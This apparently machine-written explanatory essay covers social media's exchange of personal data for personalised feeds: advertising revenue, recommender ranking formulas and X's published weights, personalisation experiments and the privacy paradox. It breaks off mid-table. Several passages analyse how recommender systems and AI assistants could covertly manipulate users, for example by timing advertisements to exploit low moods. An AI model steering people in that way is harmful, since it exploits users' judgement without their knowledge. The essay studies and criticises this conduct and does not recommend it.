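# Personal Data for Engaging Content: What Social Media's Exchange Implies for Manipulation by More Capable AI

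## What social media users give and what they get

Social media platforms are online services where people publish posts, photographs and videos, follow one another, and view what others post. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit and X are among the largest. Joining is usually free because advertisers buy space between the posts. The platforms use data about each user to choose which advertisements and posts that user sees. People have argued for years over whether this is a good bargain for users, and the argument now extends to AI assistants, which can learn a great deal about a person through conversation. Some social media companies also build these assistants.

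### Who pays for a free service

An advertising-funded platform deals with both users and advertisers. Users provide their attention, data about themselves, and most of the posts. In return, they get a feed, the running list of items on the screen. Advertisers pay for the chance to show a message to people likely to act on it.

Suppose a woman opens Instagram on the bus. A recommender system, which is software that predicts how she will respond to each available item, ranks what she sees. An advertisement appears every few posts. She watches one video to the end, skips two others and taps an advertisement for a rucksack. The app records all of this and uses the records to help predict how she will respond to posts and advertisements on her next visit. Measurable responses such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits are usually called engagement.

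The US Federal Trade Commission's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), a staff report on nine large companies, describes social media services as "zero price" and traces most of their revenue to advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue from advertising between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). About 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day in September, so advertisers paid roughly $17 per daily user for the three months.

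That income can grow if the company shows more advertisements or charges more for each one. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it delivered 14 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 12 per cent higher. Multiplied together, these increases account for nearly all of the 28 per cent growth in revenue. The number of advertisements rises when more people visit, when they stay longer, or when the company raises the ad load, the share of the feed that consists of advertisements. The price depends partly on how reliably an advertisement reaches somebody who will respond, and data about users helps the company find those people.

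### Declared, behavioural and inferred data

Declared data is what a user knowingly enters, such as the name of her old school. Behavioural data is the record of what she does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, give the example of a website logging how long a visitor browses, which few visitors think of as telling the site anything. Inferred data is what the company works out from the rest. Age is a simple case: several companies in the FTC's study estimated whether a user was, say, between 13 and 17. FTC commissioner Bedoya noticed that some of them estimated only ages above 13, so that their software could place a user at 13 or 14 but never at 12. (US law puts extra duties on services that collect data from children under 13.)

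Facebook encouraged people to provide phone numbers for security and then used the numbers for advertising, a practice Chopra (2019) criticized in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. Some companies also bought data from brokers, including household income, and FTC staff found that companies often could not list all the data they held. Companies can also infer facts about a user from other people's data. If thousands of users with similar habits turn out to be expecting a child, the software can guess that another user with those habits is too, even if that user has told nobody. Keeping a fact private therefore gives only limited protection against a company inferring it.

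A user model is whatever a system stores or infers about one person and uses to predict their responses. Personalisation means changing what the system shows or says according to that model.

### Wants, considered preferences and needs

A feed that fits its user well might be serving a momentary want, a considered preference or a need. A momentary want is the pull towards the next video. A considered preference is what the person wants on reflection, as she would state it in a survey or show it by a choice made in advance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and let the recommender take account of the answer. They add that a platform has a conflict of interest with users who answer "less". A need is something whose absence harms a person whether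 or not she is thinking about it, such as sleep, company or a flood warning.

Clicks most directly record what users want in the moment. Volha Litvinets, in the Carnegie Council's *Why we should worry about AI-powered online marketing* (2021), connects clicks with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "fast" thinking, which here means quick, unconsidered decisions to follow a link or keep scrolling. Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they do. That inference is reasonable for a weekly shop but less reliable for late-night scrolling.

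Many users would nevertheless say that they need their feed. People who experience content as a need feel deprived, more than inconvenienced, when they lose it, and they return to it without much sense of choosing. The feeling can be justified. A migrant whose whole family talks in one group chat does need that chat, or something like it. But habit also produces the feeling, as does knowing that everyone else is there. In *Social Media Privacy*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, likens the platforms' methods to those of casinos and links them to compulsive use among minors. These cases can feel much the same to the user, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence of its cause.

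### What counts as manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She could persuade them by pointing out that summer shoppers stay out longer and that working late will bring commissions, or by offering overtime pay. She could also coerce them by threatening to fire anyone who refuses, which would leave them only one acceptable option. In each case the staff know what she is doing and decide with that in mind, which they could not do if she were manipulating them.

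Manipulation doesn't have to involve a lie or leave the person worse off. In another example, somebody who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking against her better judgement. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. The articles are true and she approves of the result, but she would still feel manipulated if she found out what her friends had done.

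Other philosophers object that manipulation can happen in full view, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that if a person can see an influence, either she cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or she can, in which case she has given in to a bad reason. They therefore conclude that Uber did not clearly manipulate its drivers by queuing up the next ride before the current one had ended, because drivers could see what was going on. By the same reasoning, a video that starts by itself after the last one is not manipulation either, and neither is much of what people resent about social media, because it is just as visible.

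They also hold that somebody must intend the influence to be hidden. This requirement is hard to apply to recommender systems, where perhaps nobody intends that. Carroll and colleagues start from this difficulty. They ask how software might manipulate people without its designers meaning it to, and sort existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria.

A system has an incentive to do whatever raises its reward in training. Suppose the reward is a user's total clicks over many weeks. Today's post can alter the user's mood or tastes, which affects next week's clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the user's state. A system trained only on the next click has far less scope to do this, since addiction takes more than one step to develop. Having the incentive does not prove that a system acts on it.

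Intent is meant to distinguish a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour is best understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they do not excuse its designers. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

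Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Most people know that feeds exist and that platforms want them to stay, but very few know why a particular video arrived at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much of this a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert.

Judging whether a feed harms someone requires comparing how they fare with how they would have fared otherwise, and nobody agrees on whether the alternative is a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all. Some influence is also welcome, as when a student asks a program to set exercises that will change what she believes about mathematics. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that the deepest harm is the loss of autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online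 manipulation*, objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to demonstrate the loss by measuring it.

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies incentive, intent and covertness to the Act's language on manipulative techniques, but warns that covertness sometimes fails as a test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A workable compromise is to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without the person noticing. This includes both the typical hidden case and more open tactics such as guilt trips.

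A user tells her running group online that she wants to finish a ten-kilometre race. If the feed shows her a sensible training plan and she follows it, the service has helped her. If a shoe company shows her a labelled advertisement that gives the price and explains the cushioning, that is persuasion, and she can weigh it. But if the system infers from her late-night scrolling that she feels worst about her body on Sunday evenings, and holds the same advertisement until then because people in that state buy more, that is manipulation, even if she ends up liking the shoes. The shoes, the data, the screen and the incentive are the same as in the persuasion case. The difference is that the system exploits a weak moment and she cannot see it doing so.

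In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering to target advertisements on that basis. Susser and colleagues judge that the practice described would undoubtedly be manipulative, and that the only open question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

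### Fair trade or extraction

On one reading the exchange is a fair trade. People let companies collect their data and get a more personal service in return, a bargain that the Carnegie Council essay treats as common knowledge. They get contact with friends, news and entertainment without paying money, and they still have the information they share. Defenders of advertising say that it informs buyers, and that personalised advertising spares them irrelevant offers. Litvinets accepts the last point only for people who already wanted to buy something. Billions of people return every day, though anyone who dislikes the terms can close their account.

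The other reading is that companies extract the data and users cannot really refuse. Shoshana Zuboff gave this view its best-known name in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In an interview with the Social Science Research Council, she explained that internet companies had more data than they needed to improve their services. They discovered that this "behavioral surplus", as she calls it, could predict who would click on which advertisement, and they set out to capture more of it without users' awareness. On this view, users fairly exchange at most the data that improves the service, and companies take the rest.

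In July 2019, the FTC settled with Facebook for $5 billion over violations of an earlier privacy order. Commissioner Chopra dissented, arguing that the penalty did not address the cause of the violations. Facebook earns more when users act, he argued, so it has reason to lengthen their visits and arrange what they see so that it "goads users into monetizable actions". Users sign take-it-or-leave-it terms that keep changing, and they could not download their own web of contacts, which made leaving harder. Staying off social media does not fully prevent data collection either, since FTC staff later found companies collecting data about people who had never signed up.

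Chopra's dissent is stronger on consent than on emotions. The FTC's investigation found that Facebook's settings misled millions of people about who could collect their data, so their consent was plainly defective. On emotions, Chopra argues that if sad or angry users engage more, the company has an incentive to make them sad or angry, but this doesn't show that it did so. More recently, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The sum suggests how seriously the company took the litigation, but a settlement is not a finding about what the feeds did.

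Both readings are compatible with people enjoying much of what they get. They differ on whether users know what they are giving up and whether they could realistically refuse. Heavy use doesn't settle this, because people might use an app every day either because they enjoy it or because they feel unable to leave.

### Three claims to test

Whether social media offers users a fair trade depends on whether the content is worth the data they give up. The fear of manipulation depends on whether that data can be used to influence them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system could satisfy people without changing what they think or do, or steer people who don't much like using it.

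1. Data buys better-fitting content. A platform that knows more about a user can choose items that suit her better than it could without the data, by some measure other than the platform's own income.

2. Users accept the price because the content satisfies them. The rival explanations are habit, ignorance of the price, and the fact that everyone they know is already there.

3. A system with a richer user model could use the same channel to steer them. This claim matters most for AI assistants, to which people explain their plans and worries in their own words. Meta launched one, a personal agent called Muse, in August 2026, and by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga.

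## How a feed uses personal data to choose content

Whether personal data leads to better-fitting content depends first on what the software does with it, and much of that is public. Engineers present their recommenders at conferences, a whistleblower leaked Facebook's internal documents, and X has published large parts of its code. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how these systems worked in early 2023 and concludes that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. Nearly all of them predict how a user will respond to a post by looking at how similar users responded to similar posts.

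### From a swipe to a ranked feed

A feed chooses content using a log of each user's behaviour, which grows quickly. Narayanan estimates that somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves data on more than half a million videos, assuming an average length of 20 seconds. Very little of this data is an opinion the user meant to give. YouTube has a thumbs-up button and runs surveys, but its researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed viewings because they had orders of magnitude more of those than of likes and survey responses.

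Age, gender and location matter mostly for new users, because the company knows little else about them. Once a user has a history, these details add much less, and the software can often infer them. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service showed them film thumbnails picturing minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users about race. Both sides could be right, since viewing habits differ enough between groups for software to pick up the pattern without being given anyone's race.

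Comparing a user's full history with billions of posts each time they open an app would take too much computation, so the software summarizes each user and each post as a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding. If two numbers were enough to describe a video, one for how funny it is and one for how informative, a comedy sketch might be (0.9, 0.1) and a lecture (0.1, 0.9). A user who mostly wants to laugh might be (0.8, 0.3). To estimate how well a video matches the user, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results, which gives the dot product. The sketch gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 and the lecture gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35, so the sketch fits this user better.

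Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody decides what each one stands for. The software adjusts them until they reproduce what users did. Researchers competing for a million-dollar prize that Netflix announced in 2006 wrote programs that could derive something like genres from only a table of who had rated which film and how highly. A user's vector is one form of user model, although its numbers would mean little to the user.

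The vectors let the system find a manageable number of candidate posts quickly. According to X's documentation (X, 2026), the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and, from all other accounts, the posts whose vectors have the highest dot product with the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the version of the code X released in 2025 produced about 1,700 candidates. This step can be rough because it only has to exclude posts with little chance of being chosen. Filters also remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by people she has blocked and anything older than 48 hours.

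A slower model then evaluates the remaining posts. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models. It takes in the user's history and the candidate posts, and estimates the probability of 15 responses to each post, including liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, following its author and reporting it. The model handles each post separately, so a post's probabilities don't depend on the other posts in the batch.

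Finally the software combines the probabilities into one number:

score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k | user, item, context)

Here k runs over the possible actions. P is the estimated probability that this user will take action k if the app shows her this item now, and the weight wₖ reflects how much the company values that action. Context includes her location, her device and what she has just been watching. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed. Personal data enters this formula through P. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that P is a forecast, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

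X published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security news site, gives these among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
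| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a given viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has collected. Some readers of the code missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the two terms come to about +0.025 and −0.012, so the like term is larger.

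The company logs what the user does next and uses it to update its predictions. One difficulty is that people pay more attention to posts at the top, so a tap on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a tap on the ninth. Another is that the company can't observe how the user responds to posts it never shows, so feeds include some unfamiliar material to test the user's interest. Narayanan singles out TikTok for doing this a lot. The same process might also change the user's tastes, but showing that would require separate evidence.

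### An example with two users

Suppose Amina runs marathons and Ben plays chess, and the app can show them two posts, one about marathon training and one about a chess opening. The company gives three actions weights close to X's: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −40 for "not interested". All the probabilities below are invented.

| Viewer and post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
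| Amina, marathon post | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| Amina, chess post | 4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | −0.08 |
| Ben, marathon post | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.14 |
| Ben, chess post | 16% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| Average viewer, marathon post | 11% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| Average viewer, chess post | 10% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.055 |

The sum for Amina and the marathon post is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 − 40 × 0.001 = 0.16. The feed shows each person the better match first, which is the marathon post for Amina and the chess post for Ben.

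Without personal data, the software still has data on how people in general respond to each post, but it can't tell Amina from Ben, so it has to use the average probabilities for both. The chess post then ranks first for everyone. Ben loses nothing, but Amina gets a post at the top of her feed that she would rather not see. If runners like Amina made up more than about 58 per cent of viewers, the marathon post would rank first and Ben would be the one to lose. An average ranking can work quite well for people with common tastes, but it gives everyone else a worse feed.

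The average viewer is also slightly more likely to like the marathon post, but it still ranks second because the company chose to value a reply ten times as much as a like. If the company counted only likes, the marathon post would rank first for the average viewer. Personal data and the choice of weights both shape what people see, and collecting more data does not improve the choice of weights.

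### How X, TikTok and Meta depart from the scheme

After scoring posts, X adjusts their ranking. It halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a floor of a quarter, so that one account can't fill the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Another program then moves similar posts apart, and a separate boost lifts some posts by little-known authors to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position. Antipov observes that X knowingly gives up some predicted response for variety.

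The system also changes quickly. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that in the 2023 version, engineers defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. X has since removed all of these and uses the transformer to infer what is relevant from the user's history. The weight on a predicted reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in August 2026. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each code release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight on "not interested" had changed from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, meant to remove the points those posts get for predicted replies, but could not confirm that X had turned this on.

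Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the code relied on something X had not released. The ranking models were missing, and all 30 ranking weights had a placeholder value of zero. The August 2026 release filled in the weights and much else. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders now have the central code that fetches and orders posts for a given user. Even so, outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

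The audit found that the 2025 code allowed Grok, X's language model, to label each post with an inferred political leaning. X could then log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it had served to each viewer. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. The logging was off by default, and they could not establish whether X had turned it on or what else might use the counts.

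Less is known about TikTok. According to Narayanan, it combines likes, comments and playing time, and gives particular weight to whether a user watched a video to the end. Following an account matters much less there than on X. YouTube predicts how many minutes a user will watch, rather than the chance of an action, as X does. It switched to this method in 2012 because ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails.

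Facebook's formula is closer to X's. In 2018 Facebook began scoring posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted actions such as likes, comments and reshares, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. That adjustment is odd if the aim is only to predict engagement, since the model could learn whether a user prefers friends to brands. Narayanan interprets it as a deliberate choice to favor friends and family. A predicted reshare initially counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook found that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Divisive posts reliably get comments, so the fix may well have backfired too. These details come from leaked documents that mostly stop in 2020. More recently, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on "merging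 LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as Bekavac and Mayer note.

Li and Gao argue that the problem is adding the terms up at all, because enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, so a post can spread on quick reactions alone. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking using posts about the 2024 US election and simulated other rules. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46 per cent on posts linking to reliable ones. Most of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried made the gap in exposure worse. Holding a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the share of exposure going to posts linking to unreliable sources by up to about 8 per cent. The result comes from a simulation and treats replies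 as a sign of thought, though Facebook's experience with comments is a reason to doubt that they always are.

The predictions are often wrong. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure was a little over 5 per cent when Narayanan wrote. Users tolerate this because swiping past an unwanted post takes almost no effort. Even a low engagement rate can be far higher than the same platform would achieve without personal data, and several experiments have measured the difference.

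### What happens without the data

The largest effect comes from online shopping. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which its homepage stopped using personal data to recommend products to a random 555,800 customers. According to CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school, their click-through rate was 75.3 per cent lower than that of customers with the normal homepage, and their page views were 33.6 per cent lower. The number of transactions was 86 per cent lower and their value 81.1 per cent lower.

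The homepage's content changed as one would expect from the example of Amina and Ben. The range of recommended products shrank from 4 million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90 per cent of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54 per cent of their page views, while the leading sellers lost 27 per cent. Sun and colleagues also found that the damage was worst for niche merchants and for the customers who had most to gain from online shopping.

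The 81 per cent figure may not measure the value of personal data in general. CKGSB doesn't say whether the falls cover only business that began on the homepage or everything these customers did on Alibaba. The first seems much more likely, since anyone who wanted a kettle could still search for one. The experiment also took data away from a system Alibaba had built to use it. A company that had to do without personal data for years would presumably design something better than a list of bestsellers. Three of the five authors also worked for Alibaba, which has an interest in showing that data regulation is costly, though this doesn't undermine the randomisation.

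In online news the gain was far smaller. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran an experiment on the website of a large German news outlet from December 2017 to May 2018. A human editor arranged the homepage, which held about 80 articles at a time. On a random half or so of visits—

chance decided afresh each time somebody opened the page—an algorithm chose the article in fourth place, using the reader's past clicks and what other people were reading that day. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits with that same reader's other visits, the algorithm's choice drew about 4 per cent more clicks than the editor's. Readers clicked on that slot about 27 times per thousand visits, so the gain was roughly one extra click.

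The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the settings differed. The German algorithm was competing with a professional who chose among 80 articles for readers who shared an interest in the day's events. Alibaba's average ranking replaced personal recommendations drawn from millions of products, and people's shopping needs have much less in common. This suggests that personal data should help most where there is a huge amount to choose from, tastes vary widely and no good editor is available. Social media meet all three conditions, so they seem more like Alibaba than like a newspaper. But a purchase is a stronger sign that someone got what she wanted than another minute of scrolling is, and neither study shows how much social media users would lose if their feeds weren't personalized.

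*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) is a small study of 88 TikTok users who spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. They sent in screenshots of their usage records and answered a survey every day. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it, enjoyed it less and reported more control over their use.

Every participant had the personalised week first, and no comparison group kept the normal feed throughout. Anything else that changed between the two weeks, such as an exam or growing boredom with the daily surveys, could account for part of the difference. Participants could presumably tell that their feed had got worse and guess what the researchers expected, which could have biased their answers about enjoyment more than the screenshots. One week is also too short to show whether people would have got used to the new feed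 or left for another app. Still, the difference is in the direction the Alibaba results would suggest, and this is the only one of these experiments that measured whether people liked what they got. The drop in enjoyment supports the claim that people get better-fitting content in exchange for their data. The increase in self-control suggests that some of the extra use with the personalised feed wasn't entirely welcome.

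Better-designed trials exist. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (SIPS, 2025), the summary of a talk at a psychology conference in June 2025, describes an experiment then under way with 700 TikTok users. Some had turned personalisation off for two weeks, while a control group carried on as normal.

 

Economists have registered two trials on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues planned to follow three groups for four weeks from December 2024. One group would use Douyin as usual, another would log out and watch as guests without personalised content, and the third would stay off it. The researchers planned to collect weekly screenshots of screen time, ask about happiness, stress and sleep, and check eight times a day whether people in the treatment groups had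 logged in. Having a control group solves the main problem with the TikTok study, but logging out probably removes more than personalisation, since guests also lose the accounts they follow.

The other Douyin trial's main outcome is whether users choose to switch off personalised recommendations. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record experiments in advance, lists 1,200 users in three groups of 400 and an end date in July 2025. The trial is large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between groups. The registrations for both Douyin trials contain designs but no results, so for now the direct evidence on social media comes largely from those 88 people.

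### Diminishing returns

The German experiment also shows how much personal data an algorithm needs to outperform an editor. For readers with up to three earlier visits on record, the editor did better. The algorithm pulled ahead at around five visits, and by 50 it was drawing 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editor. Further visits made little difference, though some readers had made over a thousand. Across all visits, including those by newcomers, the algorithm drew 1.1 per cent fewer clicks than the editor. Data on what other people were reading was not enough to beat the editor, so the algorithm's advantage came from personal data.

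Readers with unusual tastes gained the most from each additional visit. For readers with tastes close to the average, the algorithm matched the editor even without personal data. Having more users on the site helped the algorithm only with these typical readers.

Old data was a poor substitute for new data. When a coding error left the algorithm without fresh information about individual readers for a week, it began to perform worse than the editor. Having a long history for a reader reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Claussen and colleagues conclude that limiting how long companies keep personal data could protect privacy without much harm to readers or revenue. That seems reasonable for news, where interests shift with events, but less obvious for a feed that serves a long-held hobby.

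Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, found a similar pattern for a different reason. They built a recommender for Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn English, and tested it on 7,750 pupils. Personalising one section of the app raised engagement by 60 per cent in that section and by 14 per cent across the whole app, so the children weren't merely moving over from other sections. The same technique that keeps people scrolling can evidently keep children reading, which is a use most parents would welcome. (The trial's headline results concern engagement, and more time with English stories is not quite the same as better English.)

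When Freadom introduced the system more widely, the estimated effect was two and a half times as large as in the trial. But the gains came mostly in each child's first weeks. The recommender found the best-matched stories early, and once a child had read them, the rest fitted less well. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of content was by then limiting the gains, and that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

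A social media platform reaches this limit later because its users keep posting, and an AI assistant that writes each answer for the person asking may hardly reach it at all. The German curve is also an unreliable guide to assistants, because it only describes the effect of adding more of one kind of data, clicks on news articles. A reader's own account of why she has stopped following the news might still add a lot, even though a fiftieth visit adds little.

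## Why people accept the exchange

Users do seem to get a better-fitting feed in exchange for their personal data, but that may not be why they hand it over. Morning Consult's *Why Americans Keep Giving Social Media Platforms Their Data* found that only about two in five social media users would trade their data for personalised content, the least popular option in the survey. By comparison, 61 per cent would trade it to stay connected with friends and family, and almost as many would do so for discounts. At least 35 per cent of people on the major platforms thought their experience would improve if nobody collected their data. They may be wrong, since the 88 TikTok users who tried a less personalised feed for a week enjoyed it less.

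Only 38 per cent of users trusted the platforms with their personal information, yet just one in five had quit a platform in the past year. The rest might value the service more than their data, or not realise what they are giving up. They might also think leaving one app is pointless because they have given up on privacy, or stay because everybody else does. Among users who distrusted the platforms, about three in four said it was too difficult to protect their data whichever services they used, and more than half wanted to be where their friends and family were. Respondents could give several reasons, and evidently did, so it is hard to tell from the survey which reasons would be enough on their own to keep someone on an app.

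Experiments can better distinguish between these explanations, because each predicts different behaviour. Someone who doesn't realise what data she is giving up should choose differently once she is shown. Someone who stays for her friends should be happy to leave if they leave too. Neither change should make much difference to someone who simply likes the service.

### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is researchers' term for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The best-known experiment on it began at MIT in 2014, when a project encouraged undergraduates to try Bitcoin. Students could keep the currency in one of several online wallets, some of which protected privacy better than others. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), 3,108 students chose a wallet, and researchers also measured their privacy preferences.

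Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, found that it took very little to make the students act against their stated preferences. A small incentive made them much less likely to protect their friends' privacy. The researchers randomised the order of the wallets on the screen, and this order affected which one the students adopted. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance, regardless of the preferences they had stated beforehand.

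The effect of order on students' wallet choices fits poorly with the idea that people don't care much about privacy and merely say they do. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy". But if a student picks a less private wallet because it came first, her choice is weak evidence of her considered preference, and perhaps no better than her survey answer, which the experiment also gives reason to doubt.

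The published version of *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving students more information about privacy trade-offs did not make them any less likely to go against their own stated preferences. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that people accept the exchange because they don't realize what they are giving up. It also makes notices on a sign-up screen look like a weak remedy. However, the students were choosing a Bitcoin wallet and may have thought that little was at stake. A notice about something they feared might have worked better.

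The amount people ask for their data is just as easy to change. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked people to value their Facebook data and varied how they put the question. Valuations were 14 to 22 per cent lower when sharing was the default than when people had to opt in. Showing people a price range of $0–50 instead of $50–100 lowered valuations by 37 to 53 per cent. A company that designs its own consent screen can therefore lower the value people place on the data it requests.

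Part of the paradox may come from treating two kinds of preference as one. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates an intrinsic preference, a taste for keeping something private, from an instrumental preference, which comes from the loss a person expects if a company uses the information against her. *Study Points to the Need to Look at Privacy Decisions*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives the example of a motorist who might willingly share her driving data until she realises that her insurer could use it to raise her premium. Lin found that intrinsic preferences were worth between $0.14 and $2.37 on average for each demographic fact, with very large differences between people. Someone who says she values privacy but gives away her age for nothing may therefore be consistent.

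An instrumental preference for privacy, however, depends on what the user expects to be done with her data. A user who expects nothing worse than targeted advertisements will ask for very little in return. Natvik and Tangerås (2024), in *Investments and privacy when consumers pay with personal data*, explain why such expectations go out of date. They distinguish the data a company collects from the information it extracts from that data. A user has some control over the data, because she can use the app less, but none over how well the company analyses it, and better AI extracts more information from the same data. Someone who joined a platform in 2015 could not have known what its software would be able to infer about her in 2026.

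### Advertisements as a price

Advertising is the part of the price that users can see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, treat it quite literally as a price, which users pay in attention instead of money. In their model, a user decides how much time t to spend on content so as to get the most out of the platform:

v(a, q, x) = max over t ≥ 0 of [ u_c(t) + u_a(a·t, q) + u_j(x) − w·t·(1 + a) ]

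The first term is what she gets from the content. The second covers advertising, where the ad load a is the time she spends on advertisements per minute of content, a·t is her total advertising time, and q is how well the advertisements match her. The third depends on x, the platform's share of the market, because a platform is worth more when other people use it. The last term is the cost. She spends t·(1 + a) minutes in total, and each minute costs her w, the value of what she could have done instead. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues allow w to include the implicit cost of giving up data as she scrolls. She joins if v, plus however much she personally likes being a member, is at least the subscription fee, which is zero for an ordinary Facebook account.

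Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero shows when she stops scrolling:

u_c′(t) = w + a·(w − u_a′)

The left-hand side is the value of one more minute of content, and the right-hand side is its full price. Suppose her time is worth 10 cents a minute, she sees 9 seconds of advertising per minute of content (a = 0.15), and a minute of advertising is worth 4 cents to her. A minute of content then costs her 10 + 0.15 × 6 = 10.9 cents, of which advertising accounts for 0.9. If better targeting made the advertising worth 7 cents a minute to her, that part would halve, and at 10 cents a minute, the value of her time, it would fall to zero.

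To test how users respond to advertising, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in 2024 and had them install a desktop browser extension. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded what they did. It then hid nearly all advertisements from 413 people, after Facebook had delivered them but before they appeared on screen. For another 538 people, it replaced many of the advertisements, one for one, with ones Facebook had meant for other participants. Each group had its own control group. In the control group for replaced advertisements, the extension swapped each advertisement for itself, so that any delay or glitch from the swapping would affect both groups equally. The main test lasted six weeks, but the extension kept working for about nineteen.

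The researchers also asked people to state the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Economists call this amount willingness to accept and use it to measure how much someone values a service.

| Outcome | Advertisements hidden | Advertisements replaced |
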